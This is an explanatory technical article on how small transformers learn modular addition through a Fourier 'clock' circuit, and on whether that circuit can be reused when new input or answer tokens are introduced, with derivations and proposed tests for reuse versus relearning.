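# Whether neural networks reuse a learned modular arithmetic circuit when the input tokens change

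## Modular addition and the circuit a network learns for it

Modular addition is addition that wraps around to zero at a fixed number, the modulus. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clock face, where the modulus is 12 and five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. For a modulus p, the numbers being added are the residues 0, 1, …, p−1, and the sum of a and b is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, when p = 7, the sum of 3 and 5 is 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

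Small neural networks can learn modular addition from examples. Since 2022, researchers have used it heavily as a test case in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights what it calculates. They found that the network gives each number a position on several circles and adds by rotation, an odd method for such a simple task. The network has to learn those positions one symbol at a time. If the same numbers then appear under symbols that were absent from training, the part of the network that does the rotating might still work, or training might have to build it again.

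### The experiment and the parts of the network

Most later work starts from the set-up in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The network reads a, b and an equals sign as three tokens (symbols from its vocabulary) and has to output a + b modulo the prime 113 at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest, so a high test score means correct sums for pairs that were not in the training set.

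The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models. It has three parts.

- The embedding is a table with one column for each token. A token reaches the network only as an index, which picks out a column, and that column is a vector of 128 learned numbers. The network also adds a learned vector for the token's position in the sequence.
- The body is everything between input table and output table. Four attention heads carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, with weights that depend on the tokens. An MLP layer of 512 neurons follows. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.
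- The unembedding is a matrix with one row for each possible answer. It turns the final vector into 113 scores, the logits. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the highest one is the network's answer.

The embedding holds 128 × 113 = 14,464 numbers for the residues, the unembedding holds another 14,464, and the body has about 197,000 weights. The two tables are independent in this network, so the vector for 5 as an input need not resemble the vector for 5 as an answer.

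A token's index carries no information about its value. The token for 6 starts out no closer to the token for 7 than to the token for 90, because all the columns start as random vectors. Shuffling the indices before training would not affect how well the network learns. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, describe their inputs as "discrete symbols with no internal structure" and conclude that, to such a network, multiplying nonzero residues modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p−1, with the symbols relabelled. For example, when p = 7, every nonzero residue is a power of 3. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so we can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network can learn about a number's size or neighbours only from the sums in which that number's token appears.

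### Late generalisation

The task became famous after Power and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied tables of this sort and found that a network can generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They named this grokking. On division modulo 97, with half the table for training, their network answered nearly all the training examples correctly in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the held-out examples.

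The network of Nanda and colleagues behaves in the same way. Training accuracy quickly reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low, and then, after around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training pairs, and here also one update of the weights.) The delay depends on the share of pairs used for training. With 30 to 50% of the pairs, the network groks. With 60% or more, it generalises at once, and with 10 or 20% it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, and saw no grokking when they removed it without adding another form of regularisation.

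High accuracy on unseen pairs shows that the network has learned more than a lookup table of the training pairs, but it doesn't show what the network has learned. Power and colleagues had noticed that the output weights of some networks formed a ring, and that repeatedly adding 8 traced a path along it. Nanda and colleagues analyzed the weights to find out what the ring was for.

### The Fourier algorithm

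They call the algorithm Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of values into regular waves. The algorithm uses a few whole numbers k, called the key frequencies. Each k gives a value w = 2πk/p.

The circuit starts with the embedding, whose column for residue a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle 2πka/p. The frequency k sets the step from one residue to the next. At k = 1, the residues are in their usual order around the circle; at k = 14 and p = 113, adding 1 to a residue moves it 14/113 of a full turn. A vector of 128 numbers can hold several circles. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the embedding had appreciable content at six of the 56 distinct frequencies, and the later layers made substantial use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

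Next the body has to get from two angles to their sum. The school identities for this are

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The reduction modulo p needs no extra step, since adding p to a number turns the point through k complete circles, back to where it started. The products are harder, because each term multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, which a weighted sum of the inputs cannot do. An attention head can form these products because it multiplies an attention weight by a vector, and both depend on the tokens. Two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two together only pass on stronger copies of all five frequencies, so the MLP has to form the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

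Neurons that only set negative values to zero can still approximate multiplication. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (x + y)² contains the term 2xy, and ReLU resembles squaring in having a symmetric part, which is the same for x and −x. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simpler network with no attention and p = 23. They trained it with ReLU and then swapped in other functions without retraining. The network still answered every sum correctly with the square or the absolute value. With a function that lacks the symmetric part, such as x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing among 23 answers. In the transformer, Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons were close to a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

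The last step compares the summed angle with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For a given answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this really is a weighted sum, and the output matrices can hold the weights. Adding up the key frequencies gives the logit for c, with a positive strength α for each frequency:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

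Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p.

The evidence for this account of the network is unusually good. The formula with five terms accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, with a remainder under 0.55% of its norm. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss (the penalty for giving the right answer too little probability) rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. When they deleted every frequency except the five from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. The loss was already only about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the absolute change was tiny, but it does mean that the deleted parts were not helping the network. Other versions of the algorithm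 exist, and a network with a different architecture or random initialization may learn one of them.

### One sum by hand

Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and the single frequency k = 1. Neighbouring residues are then 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. The embedding supplies

cos = −0.901, sin = 0.434 for the residue 3

cos = −0.223, sin = −0.975 for the residue 5

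The identities give

cos of the sum = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.623

sin of the sum = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.782

Those are the coordinates of the point at 51.4 degrees, the position of residue 1. The output matrix scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its point and this one. The first column of scores in the table uses only k = 1. The second adds the same calculation at k = 2, and the third also adds k = 3, all with equal weight.

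| Candidate answer c | k = 1 | k = 1, 2 | k = 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than 0 and 2, which are next to it on the circle. At k = 2 those two are much farther from it, and at k = 3 they are almost opposite it. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle.

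For the same total strength, the right answer gets a higher probability when the network spreads that strength over three frequencies, as in the last column, than when it uses only one. If the network puts strength 3 on the first frequency and none on the others, the right answer gets a logit of 3, its two neighbours get 1.87 each, and the right answer has a probability of 59% after the softmax. If it spreads the same total over three frequencies, the right answer still gets a logit of 3, but its probability is 85%.

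At p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the nearest wrong one. Whatever k is, some wrong answer lies one step away on the circle and scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Putting the right logit one unit ahead would take a strength of about 650, and weight decay penalises large weights. Nanda and colleagues show how the five frequencies in their network avoid this problem. At k = 14, the answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full circle. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.96), but at k = 52 it scores about −0.65. (The paper prints −0.56, which looks like a slip.) If all five frequencies have strength 1, the right answer scores 5, the one off by 8 about 1.4, and the one off by 16 about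 2.6.

The number of frequencies a network needs depends partly on how large a margin it has to reach. The explicit weights in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) solve the task using every frequency, and their waves cancel everywhere except at the right answer, as in the last column of the table. A corollary in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that far fewer frequencies, on the order of log n for a modulus n, are enough for a margin that also grows like log n. The number of frequencies in trained networks closely follows a logarithmic curve.

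Networks without attention have another reason to use several frequencies. In these networks, the wave for each k is multiplied by cos²(w(a−b)/2), which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on that circle. That frequency then contributes almost nothing for the pair, so others have to compensate. For neurons that square their inputs, He and colleagues prove that even using all the frequencies doesn't completely remove the effect of this factor. The logits have a peak at a + b and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. The false peaks do no harm once the weights are large enough.

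### How the circuit forms during training

After identifying the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network depended on them at saved checkpoints from the training run. They computed the loss with only those frequencies present and again with only those removed. They divide the run into three phases.

During memorisation, which lasts until about epoch 1,400, the network fits the training pairs without using the five key frequencies. Circuit formation follows and lasts until about epoch 9,400. Training loss and test loss stay flat in this phase, but the network relies more and more on the key frequencies to fit the training pairs, and the sum of its squared weights falls. During cleanup, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly drops. Test accuracy therefore jumps only after the network has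 built the circuit, because until then the remains of the memorised solution interfere with its answers on new pairs.

The usual explanation is that two solutions compete. The network learns a memorised table more quickly, but a circuit that generalises can produce the same logits with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, credits this account to Varma and colleagues (2023) and notes that it correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised stops doing so after further training on too few examples.

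In later work, He and colleagues also count three stages but divide them differently. In their network, which trained on 75% of the pairs, waves of all frequencies already grow inside each neuron during memorisation, at different speeds. Weight decay then prunes all but the strongest wave in each neuron, and the test loss falls sharply while the weights as a whole are still growing. In the slow final stage, weight decay dominates. Nanda and colleagues studied a different network with a different modulus, so the two accounts need not conflict. However, the epochs they report come from one network, and even their own repeat runs reached the later phases at other times.

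A network's hidden layer can also support correct answers before its output layer produces them. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks with one hidden layer at p = 31 and tracked them over 7,500 updates during which the training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90% in every run. At intervals, they also fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did.

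Suppose someone assigns 113 new tokens to the same 113 residues after a network is trained. The embedding has no trained columns for the new tokens. The attention and MLP weights are still fitted to products of waves at five particular frequencies, and the unembedding still converts summed angles into the old answer tokens. Which of these parts can stay as they are?

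## What new embeddings must supply for the old circuit to work

The body can stay as it is, and so can the unembedding if the task keeps the old answer tokens, so only the new embedding columns are missing. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies a similar network that composes permutations of five objects, and describes its embedding and unembedding as memorised lookup tables. If that is right for addition too, everything specific to an input token is in its embedding column, and we can ask which columns would make the old body add correctly.

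The derivation below is original and unpublished, except for the steps that cite a paper. It treats the body as an ideal angle adder. On each circle, the body takes two input angles and passes only their sum to the unembedding.

Trained bodies only approximate this. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares two accounts of what happens after the embedding puts the numbers on circles. In the Clock account, which is much closer to an ideal adder, the body computes the point at the summed angle. In the Pizza account, the body first adds the two points as vectors, and the resulting vector is shorter the farther apart the points are.

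### When the old answer tokens stay

The simplest solution is to copy the old embeddings. If the new token for 5 has the same embedding column as the old token for 5, the body receives the same numbers as before and returns the same result. This works for any trained network, regardless of how its body does the addition.

A full copy is more than an ideal adder needs. The adder uses two coordinates for each key frequency, or ten directions in the network of Nanda and colleagues, so the other 118 directions of the new vector could hold anything. A trained body may still respond to them slightly, so random numbers there could do some harm. Small errors in the angles matter less. If the summed angle is off by 10 degrees, the cosine for the right answer drops only from 1 to 0.985. At p = 113, that error is about three steps along the circle, so a wrong answer would score highest on that circle,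 and the other circles would have to outweigh it.

Could the new tokens copy the old columns in some other order? Let σ(a) be the residue whose old column the new token for a copies. The network then answers σ(a) + σ(b), so we need

σ(a) + σ(b) = a + b (mod p) for all a and b.

Setting b = a gives 2σ(a) = 2a. When p is odd, we can divide by 2 to get σ(a) = a, so only the identity relabelling works.

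This depends on p being odd and on both inputs using the same table. With modulus 12, as on a clock face, shifting every number by six also works, because the two inputs' shifts add up to a full turn. With separate tables for the first and second number, we could shift every first number forward by s and every second number back by s, for any s, which gives p solutions.

Training can also put a token at an angle that matches no residue, which allows one more kind of solution. Rotating all the new tokens by 180 degrees on one circle leaves every sum unchanged, because each sum then contains two half turns, which cancel. We can do this separately on each circle, so a network with five circles has 2⁵ = 32 settings of the angles that give identical answers on an ideal adder. For odd p, no residue is exactly opposite another, so copying never produces the rotated solutions.

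### When training also replaces the answer tokens

A new unembedding gives much more freedom. Suppose again that the new token for a copies the column of σ(a). The body produces the position σ(a) + σ(b), and the new unembedding has to assign the answer a + b to that position. There are p positions and p answers, so each answer c gets exactly one position, ρ(c), and we need

σ(a) + σ(b) = ρ(a + b).

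With b = 0 this gives ρ(a) = σ(a) + σ(0). Substituting that back, we get σ(a) + σ(b) = σ(a + b) + σ(0). The function τ(a) = σ(a) − σ(0) therefore satisfies τ(a + b) = τ(a) + τ(b). Every residue is a sum of ones, so τ(a) is just a times τ(1). If we write u for τ(1) and s for σ(0), the solutions are

σ(a) = ua + s and ρ(c) = uc + 2s.

For a prime p, s can be any residue, and u can be any residue except zero, which would put all the tokens in the same place. That makes p(p − 1) relabellings. For p = 7 there are 42, out of 5,040 ways to order seven residues. For p = 97 there are 9,312. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) used this modulus when it froze trained bodies and learned both tables from scratch.

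Take σ(a) = 3a + 1 modulo 7. The answer tokens then have to sit at ρ(c) = 3c + 2.

| Residue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of its new input token | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Position of its new answer token | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

To add 2 and 4, the body receives positions 0 and 6 and returns position 6, which the new unembedding maps to the answer 6. The old unembedding would also give 6, but only because 6 is the one answer that keeps its old position. For 1 + 3, the body receives positions 4 and 3 and returns position 0, which the new unembedding maps to 4 and the old one would map to 0. With the old unembedding, only 7 of the 49 sums would be right, which is no better than guessing.

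The shift of 2s in the answers has a counterpart in a proof from *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026). The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, where each neuron responds to a wave in a and a wave in b. The waves can have any nonzero frequencies and start at random angles. If each neuron's output wave starts at the sum of its two input angles, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

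An ideal adder would allow more than p(p − 1) solutions because it handles each circle separately. The new tables could, for example, use u = 3 on one circle and u = 5 on another. Copying old columns can't produce this mixture, and a trained body might handle it badly because its training only included p combinations of positions across the circles, one for each residue. A trained body may also pass on some information about a − b, as He and colleagues' formula for networks without attention implies. A new unembedding might use that information to separate answers, at least for some pairs, under a relabelling that an ideal adder rules out.

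### Measured frequencies can change while the body does not

Researchers usually find the key frequencies by listing the embedding columns in order of residue and taking a Fourier transform. Under a relabelling, the new token for a sits on circle k at the angle

2πk(ua + s)/p = 2π(uk)a/p + a constant.

The Fourier transform therefore gives the frequency uk, although the tokens lie on the same circle as before and the body processes them in the same way.

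Nanda and colleagues found a network that computed with the key frequencies {14, 35, 41, 42, 52} at p = 113. If u = 3, frequencies 14, 41, 42 and 52 become 42, 10, 13 and 43. Frequency 35 becomes 105, which is the same as 8 because frequencies k and p − k describe the same circle traversed in opposite directions. The same body therefore appears to use {8, 10, 13, 42, 43} for the new tokens. The 42 in both sets is misleading, because the circle with frequency 42 for the new tokens had frequency 14 for the old ones.

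*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses the same fact to compare neurons from different networks. When the modulus is prime, multiplying the residues by a suitable number turns a neuron of any frequency into one of frequency 1. After this remapping, neurons from quite different architectures look alike. Chughtai and colleagues also found that the components a network uses vary between training runs of the same kind of network. So a set of frequencies identifies a body poorly, even with the original tokens.

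If the old unembedding stays, u must be 1, so reuse by an ideal adder predicts the same frequencies as before, and a new set would be evidence against it. If training replaces both the embedding and the unembedding, a new set of frequencies is compatible with an unchanged body. Sometimes comparing frequencies can't detect a relabelling. In the two-layer network of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which is trained on all input pairs, every frequency occurs about equally often, so multiplying them all by u only permutes them.

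### How many sums the new tokens need

With the old answer tokens in place, each training example is an equation. If the new tokens for a and b stand at unknown positions x(a) and x(b), an example says that x(a) + x(b) equals a known number. For p = 97 there are 97 unknowns, so fewer than 97 equations cannot determine them. (A solver that knew in advance that no two tokens share a value could manage with fewer, but training has no such rule.)

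Ninety-seven pairs are enough if we choose them well. The first pair adds the new token for 0 to itself. The answer is 0, so 2x(0) = 0 and therefore x(0) = 0, where x(0) is the token's value. The other 96 pairs add the token for 0 to each of the other tokens, and each answer gives the value of one more token. These 97 values determine the answers to all 9,409 pairs. In their main experiments, Furuta and colleagues train on 30% of the table, which is about 2,823 pairs, or 29 times as many.

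A network trained from scratch has to learn from the examples both that the task is addition and how to add. Here the body already adds, so the examples only have to determine which token has which value. Randomly chosen pairs are less efficient, because some tokens come up many times before others appear at all. A random set of about 400 pairs would still include every token about 98% of the time, and in nearly all those cases it would also determine every token's value.

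The minimum is higher if the unembedding must also be learned, because there are then 194 unknown positions, 97 for inputs and 97 for answers. Even the complete table does not determine u and s, and determining everything else takes 192 equations.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, made a similar count for a small model that adds two embeddings and passes the result to a trainable decoder. They define the critical training size as the least data that determines the arrangement of the embeddings, which in some cases is unique up to linear transformations. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 5, without wrapping around, they show that eight of the 21 possible sums are enough. (One of the eight appears twice in their list, so seven will do.)

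Gradient descent may need many more examples than these minimums, for several reasons. One is that it adjusts continuous vectors rather than choosing among 97 positions. Suppose the training set is the 97 sums of a new token with itself. These determine every residue, as the 97 sums above do, since 2x(a) = 2a gives x(a) = a. But they don't determine the angles, because doubling an angle gives the same result as doubling the opposite angle. Each token could therefore be on the wrong side of any circle and still satisfy its own equation. If one token is on the wrong side and another is not, their sum is off by half a turn. The sums with the token for 0 prevent this by forcing all the tokens to the same side.

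A new column also has 128 numbers, and one or two examples barely constrain most of them. Training could find a vector that lies off the circles and happens to produce the right answer in those examples, but fails in every other sum. More examples per token make this less likely. With 2,823 pairs, each token appears about 58 times.

More data can also speed up learning once the minimum is reached. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the rate at which embeddings approach their final arrangement is usually zero when the training data include less than about 40% of the sums for the numbers 0 to 9. Above that threshold, the rate rises on average with the amount of data. Their trained models usually fell well short of the ideal models in the theory, but the decoder was learning at the same time, so the gap may be a different size when the body is frozen.

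### Multiplication on the same body

In an ideal adder, the embedding and unembedding alone set the modulus, because they determine the spacing of the points on the circle. The same body could add modulo 96 as easily as modulo 97 if both placed their points 3.75 degrees apart instead of 3.71 (at frequency 1).

This matters because multiplying nonzero residues amounts to adding exponents, as Power and colleagues pointed out. Modulo 97, each nonzero residue is a power of 5, and the exponents, called discrete logarithms, add modulo 96. A body that learned to add can multiply if the new embedding places each nonzero residue according to its discrete logarithm and the new unembedding does the same for the answers. The old unembedding would not work because its answers are arranged for sums.

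Networks that learn multiplication from scratch seem to arrive at this arrangement. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero. With the residues in their usual order, the embedding has no key frequencies, which fits an earlier finding by Furuta and colleagues that multiplication uses all frequencies. After Nguyen reordered the residues by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their Fourier energy at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. About 80% of repeat runs with other random seeds showed the same mechanism.

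The pattern also appears outside transformers. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found that a kernel method, which has no layers of neurons, learns features for multiplication that show a regular striped structure only after this reordering.

These results show that a multiplication network adds angles, but not that the body of an addition network could be reused for multiplication. A trained body may depend on the particular combinations of angles it was trained on, and multiplication supplies different ones. More direct evidence comes from Furuta and colleagues, who found that frozen addition and multiplication bodies each sped up learning of the other task.

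Zero is an exception, because no power of 5 is zero. No angle would work for it either, because adding any other token's angle would have to leave it unchanged. Of the 9,409 pairs, 193 contain a zero. A network that got all of these wrong and everything else right would still score 97.9%, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that it handles zero correctly.

If the body really multiplies sines and cosines, as in the angle-sum identities, the embedding can include zero by placing it at the centre of every circle, where both coordinates are 0. Every product involving zero is then 0, so the circles add nothing to any answer's score. If the unembedding gives the answer 0 a small constant score, that answer scores highest in exactly these cases, and for other pairs the right answer easily outscores it. A trained body may not handle a point at the centre sensibly, since no residue was there during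 its training.

### Operations that depend on the order of the inputs

A symmetric adder cannot compute some operations, such as 2a + b, with any embedding table that both inputs share. Swapping the inputs gives the adder the same two vectors in the other order, so it returns the same result. But 2a + b changes when we swap a and b, unless they are equal. Modulo 7, for example, a = 1 and b = 2 should give 4, while a = 2 and b = 1 should give 5. A new unembedding can't help, because it receives the same input in both cases.

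At best, the network is correct on one of the two orders of each pair of different residues, and on every pair of equal residues. For p = 97, that is 4,753 of the 9,409 pairs, or 50.5%. The same limit applies to subtraction.

The small model of Liu and colleagues has this limit by design, because it first adds the two embeddings. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) includes an intervention that also forces a network to combine its input tokens symmetrically. Using a separate embedding table for each input removes the limit, because the first table can put a at position 2a and the adder can then compute 2a + b. In *Learning Words in Groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) used a network with separate input weights for a and b. It learned operations such as a²b (2a + b in additive notation), including on groups where the group operation itself depends on order.

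An ordinary transformer uses one embedding table for both inputs, but its body need not be symmetric. It can give the two positions different attention weights or treat the last token differently from the ones before it. Furuta and colleagues report that a model with a frozen addition body could learn 2a + b with new tables, so the body cannot have been an exactly symmetric adder.

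## How reuse is told apart from relearning

If a frozen body works with new tables, the old circuit can serve the new tokens. Ordinary training freezes nothing, though, and may change a body that would have worked as it was. Suppose a network has learned addition modulo 97. Someone gives it 97 more tokens for the same residues, and after further training it adds those correctly too. Three different things could have happened in the body:

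- One shared circuit. The new embedding columns place the residues on the old circles, and the same neurons add for both vocabularies. This is reuse.
- The old circuit rewritten. The weights have changed so much that they add the new tokens in a different way and no longer add the old ones.
- A second circuit beside the first. Some neurons add the old tokens and others add the new ones.

Accuracy on the new tokens is the same in all three cases. A network can also reuse only part of its circuit, for example by sharing three of its circles and relearning the other two.

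Even a small body may have room for a second circuit. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer of about 290,000 parameters that learned to add, multiply and compute a² + b² modulo 97, with a separate output layer for each task. The three tasks may share parts of a circuit, so the result shows only that one body can support several operations.

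However, a network that builds a second circuit may not keep the first. With the learning rate and weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used, a weight that has no effect on the training loss shrinks by 0.1% at every step and halves in about 700 steps. If the old sums are no longer in the training data, the unused circuit fades, and a network that briefly had two circuits will look as if it had rewritten the first.

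Where no source is named, the predictions below are deductions from the Fourier algorithm, not published results.

### Training speed and data

The easiest test is to count the training steps until the network answers held-out sums correctly, and to find the smallest training set that lets it do so. If the old and new tokens share a circuit, training only has to find the new columns, so both numbers should be far lower than for a network trained from scratch. Learning a second circuit should take about as long as learning the original did. Rewriting the original could take any time up to that, because the old weights may be a good starting point even for a different circuit.

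Small training sets best distinguish reuse from relearning. At p = 97, 5% of the table is 470 pairs, and each new token appears in about ten of them. That is enough to determine every token's value if the body already performs modular addition. A network trained from scratch would probably not generalise from so few pairs, since Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise from 10 or 20% of the table.

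Learning speed is weak evidence of which part of the network was responsible. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, took a one-layer network that had grokked addition modulo 113, moved some of its parts into fresh networks and trained these to compute 2a + b. Each combination of parts had 12 runs of up to 30,000 steps. With only the old unembedding, all 12 runs reached 90% accuracy, after 2,596 steps on average. With the old body as well, they took 1,158 steps on average. A network keeps both parts when only its input tokens change, but the unembedding alone gave more than 90% of the advantage that the two together had over a fresh network.

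The old body did not help without its unembedding. None of those 12 runs reached 90%, while two of the 12 runs from scratch did. A useful body can therefore fail the speed test when both tables are new, possibly because the random tables cause large, misdirected updates early on that damage the old circuit before the tables adapt to it. Jia's task was also a harder test of reuse than addition with new tokens would be, because an ideal adder can't compute 2a + b from a shared embedding table.

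A difference in speed between two starting points may also come from the size of their weights rather than from circuits. Jia rescaled each transferred part to the size of the fresh weights it replaced. When the old embedding alone was transferred without rescaling, the average time rose from 4,221 to 18,033 steps.

### Freezing the body, or measuring how far it moves

Freezing the network's body rules out relearning inside it. If training changes only the new embedding columns and the network learns to answer held-out sums correctly, the old weights must perform whatever part of the computation the columns don't.

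That last condition matters because the new table contains 12,416 trainable numbers, and a new unembedding would add as many again. Training may fit the tables to whatever the body computes, and even a random body may be enough for that. Success also shows only that the old body can be reused, not that it would have stayed the same if it had been free to train. If training fails, the old body could still be reused, because a copy of the old columns would always work and training simply didn't find suitable ones.

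Researchers can also keep only part of the body. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes networks that start with either trained attention layers or trained MLP layers and random weights everywhere else, including the embedding. These networks often did better than ones that kept all the trained weights, and the attention layers transferred most consistently. A similar test on an addition network would show whether the attention heads, the MLP, or only the two together are worth keeping.

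When the body is free to train, one can measure how far its weights move by dividing the norm of their change by the norm of the original weights. This distance should be small if the network reuses the circuit and large if it rewrites it. If the network learns a second circuit, most of the movement should be in neurons that contributed little to the first.

The distance can be large when nothing important has changed. Weight decay that shrinks the whole body by 20% produces a distance of 0.2, although every weight vector still points the same way. If a ReLU neuron's input weights double and its output weights halve, the network computes the same function. But when the two sets of weights are initially equally long, that change moves the neuron's combined weight vector by 79% of its original length.

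Measuring the direction of a network's weight vector separately from its length helps tell reuse from relearning. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) took pairs of half-trained networks, combined the length of one network's weight vector with the direction of the other's, and continued training. In all 40 combinations, the final set of frequencies was closer to that of the network that supplied the direction, and length had no measurable effect on it.

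A network's body also changes during training when the tokens stay the same. In Truong's networks, the frequencies in the embedding kept changing after test accuracy had jumped, and the median time to complete 90% of this change was between 1,250 and 1,850 steps. In Jia's one-layer networks, accuracy dropped by an average of 22 points at some point in the 1,500 steps after reaching 95%, then recovered. The fair comparison for a network given new tokens is therefore a copy that keeps training on the old tokens for the same number of steps.

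### Looking for the old frequencies

Fourier analysis works on the new embedding as it does on the old one. It also works on the neuron-to-logit map, which is the product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding and gives each neuron's effect on each answer. For this map, the transform is taken over the answers. If the network reuses the old circuit, the old key frequencies should appear in both the new embedding and the neuron-to-logit map. If it rewrites the circuit, a new set of frequencies will often replace them, and if it learns a second circuit, new frequencies will often appear alongside the old ones.

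A partial match between the old and new frequencies is weak evidence of reuse. At p = 97 there are 48 distinct frequencies. If two networks each used five at random, they would share at least one 44% of the time, but all five only once in 1.7 million cases. If the answer tokens are new as well, a relabelling can multiply all the frequencies by a common factor, so the analyst has to compare the new set with all 48 multiples of the old one. A full match by chance is still unlikely, at about 1 in 36,000.

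A full match could also occur when the network learns a new circuit. If the network keeps its old unembedding, that matrix already turns waves at the five old frequencies into answers and probably does little with other frequencies. Any circuit that training builds will then tend to use the same five frequencies, even if it uses different neurons.

The residues also have to be listed in an order that suits the task. Truong compares two networks by the cosine similarity of their embeddings' power spectra, which is 1 when the spectra have the same shape and 0 when they have no frequency in common. Two artificial multiplication circuits with different frequencies had a similarity of 0.9998 when Truong listed the residues in their usual order and 0.0000 when he ordered them by discrete logarithm.

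Nanda and colleagues defined two measures, restricted and excluded loss, that test whether the network's answers depend on the key frequencies. They compute the logits for every pair (a, b) and write them as a sum of waves in a and b. For the restricted loss, they keep the constant term and the terms that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies (20 terms for five frequencies), set the others to zero, and recompute the loss. For the excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies. They measure it on the training pairs, because a network that has memorised those pairs can still answer them without the key frequencies.

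These measures can be applied to a second vocabulary by using the new tokens as inputs and keeping the key frequencies of the old circuit. If the two vocabularies share the circuit, the restricted loss should fall together with the training loss, and the excluded loss should stay high throughout, since the network can't compute the answer without the old frequencies. If the network first memorises the new sums and then builds a circuit, the excluded loss should fall early and rise later, as it did in the original training run. A circuit with new frequencies would leave the restricted loss high.

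Both measures change the logits after the network has computed them. They show which waves the answers depend on, but two separate groups of neurons can produce the same waves.

### Removing and copying the activity of neurons

To tell those groups apart, we can disable neurons from the old circuit and test both vocabularies. Before the new tokens arrive, we assign each neuron to the frequency that best explains its activity. After training on the new tokens, we replace the activity of one frequency's neurons with its average over all inputs. This removes the same wave for both vocabularies if they share a circuit, but only for the old tokens if there are two circuits.

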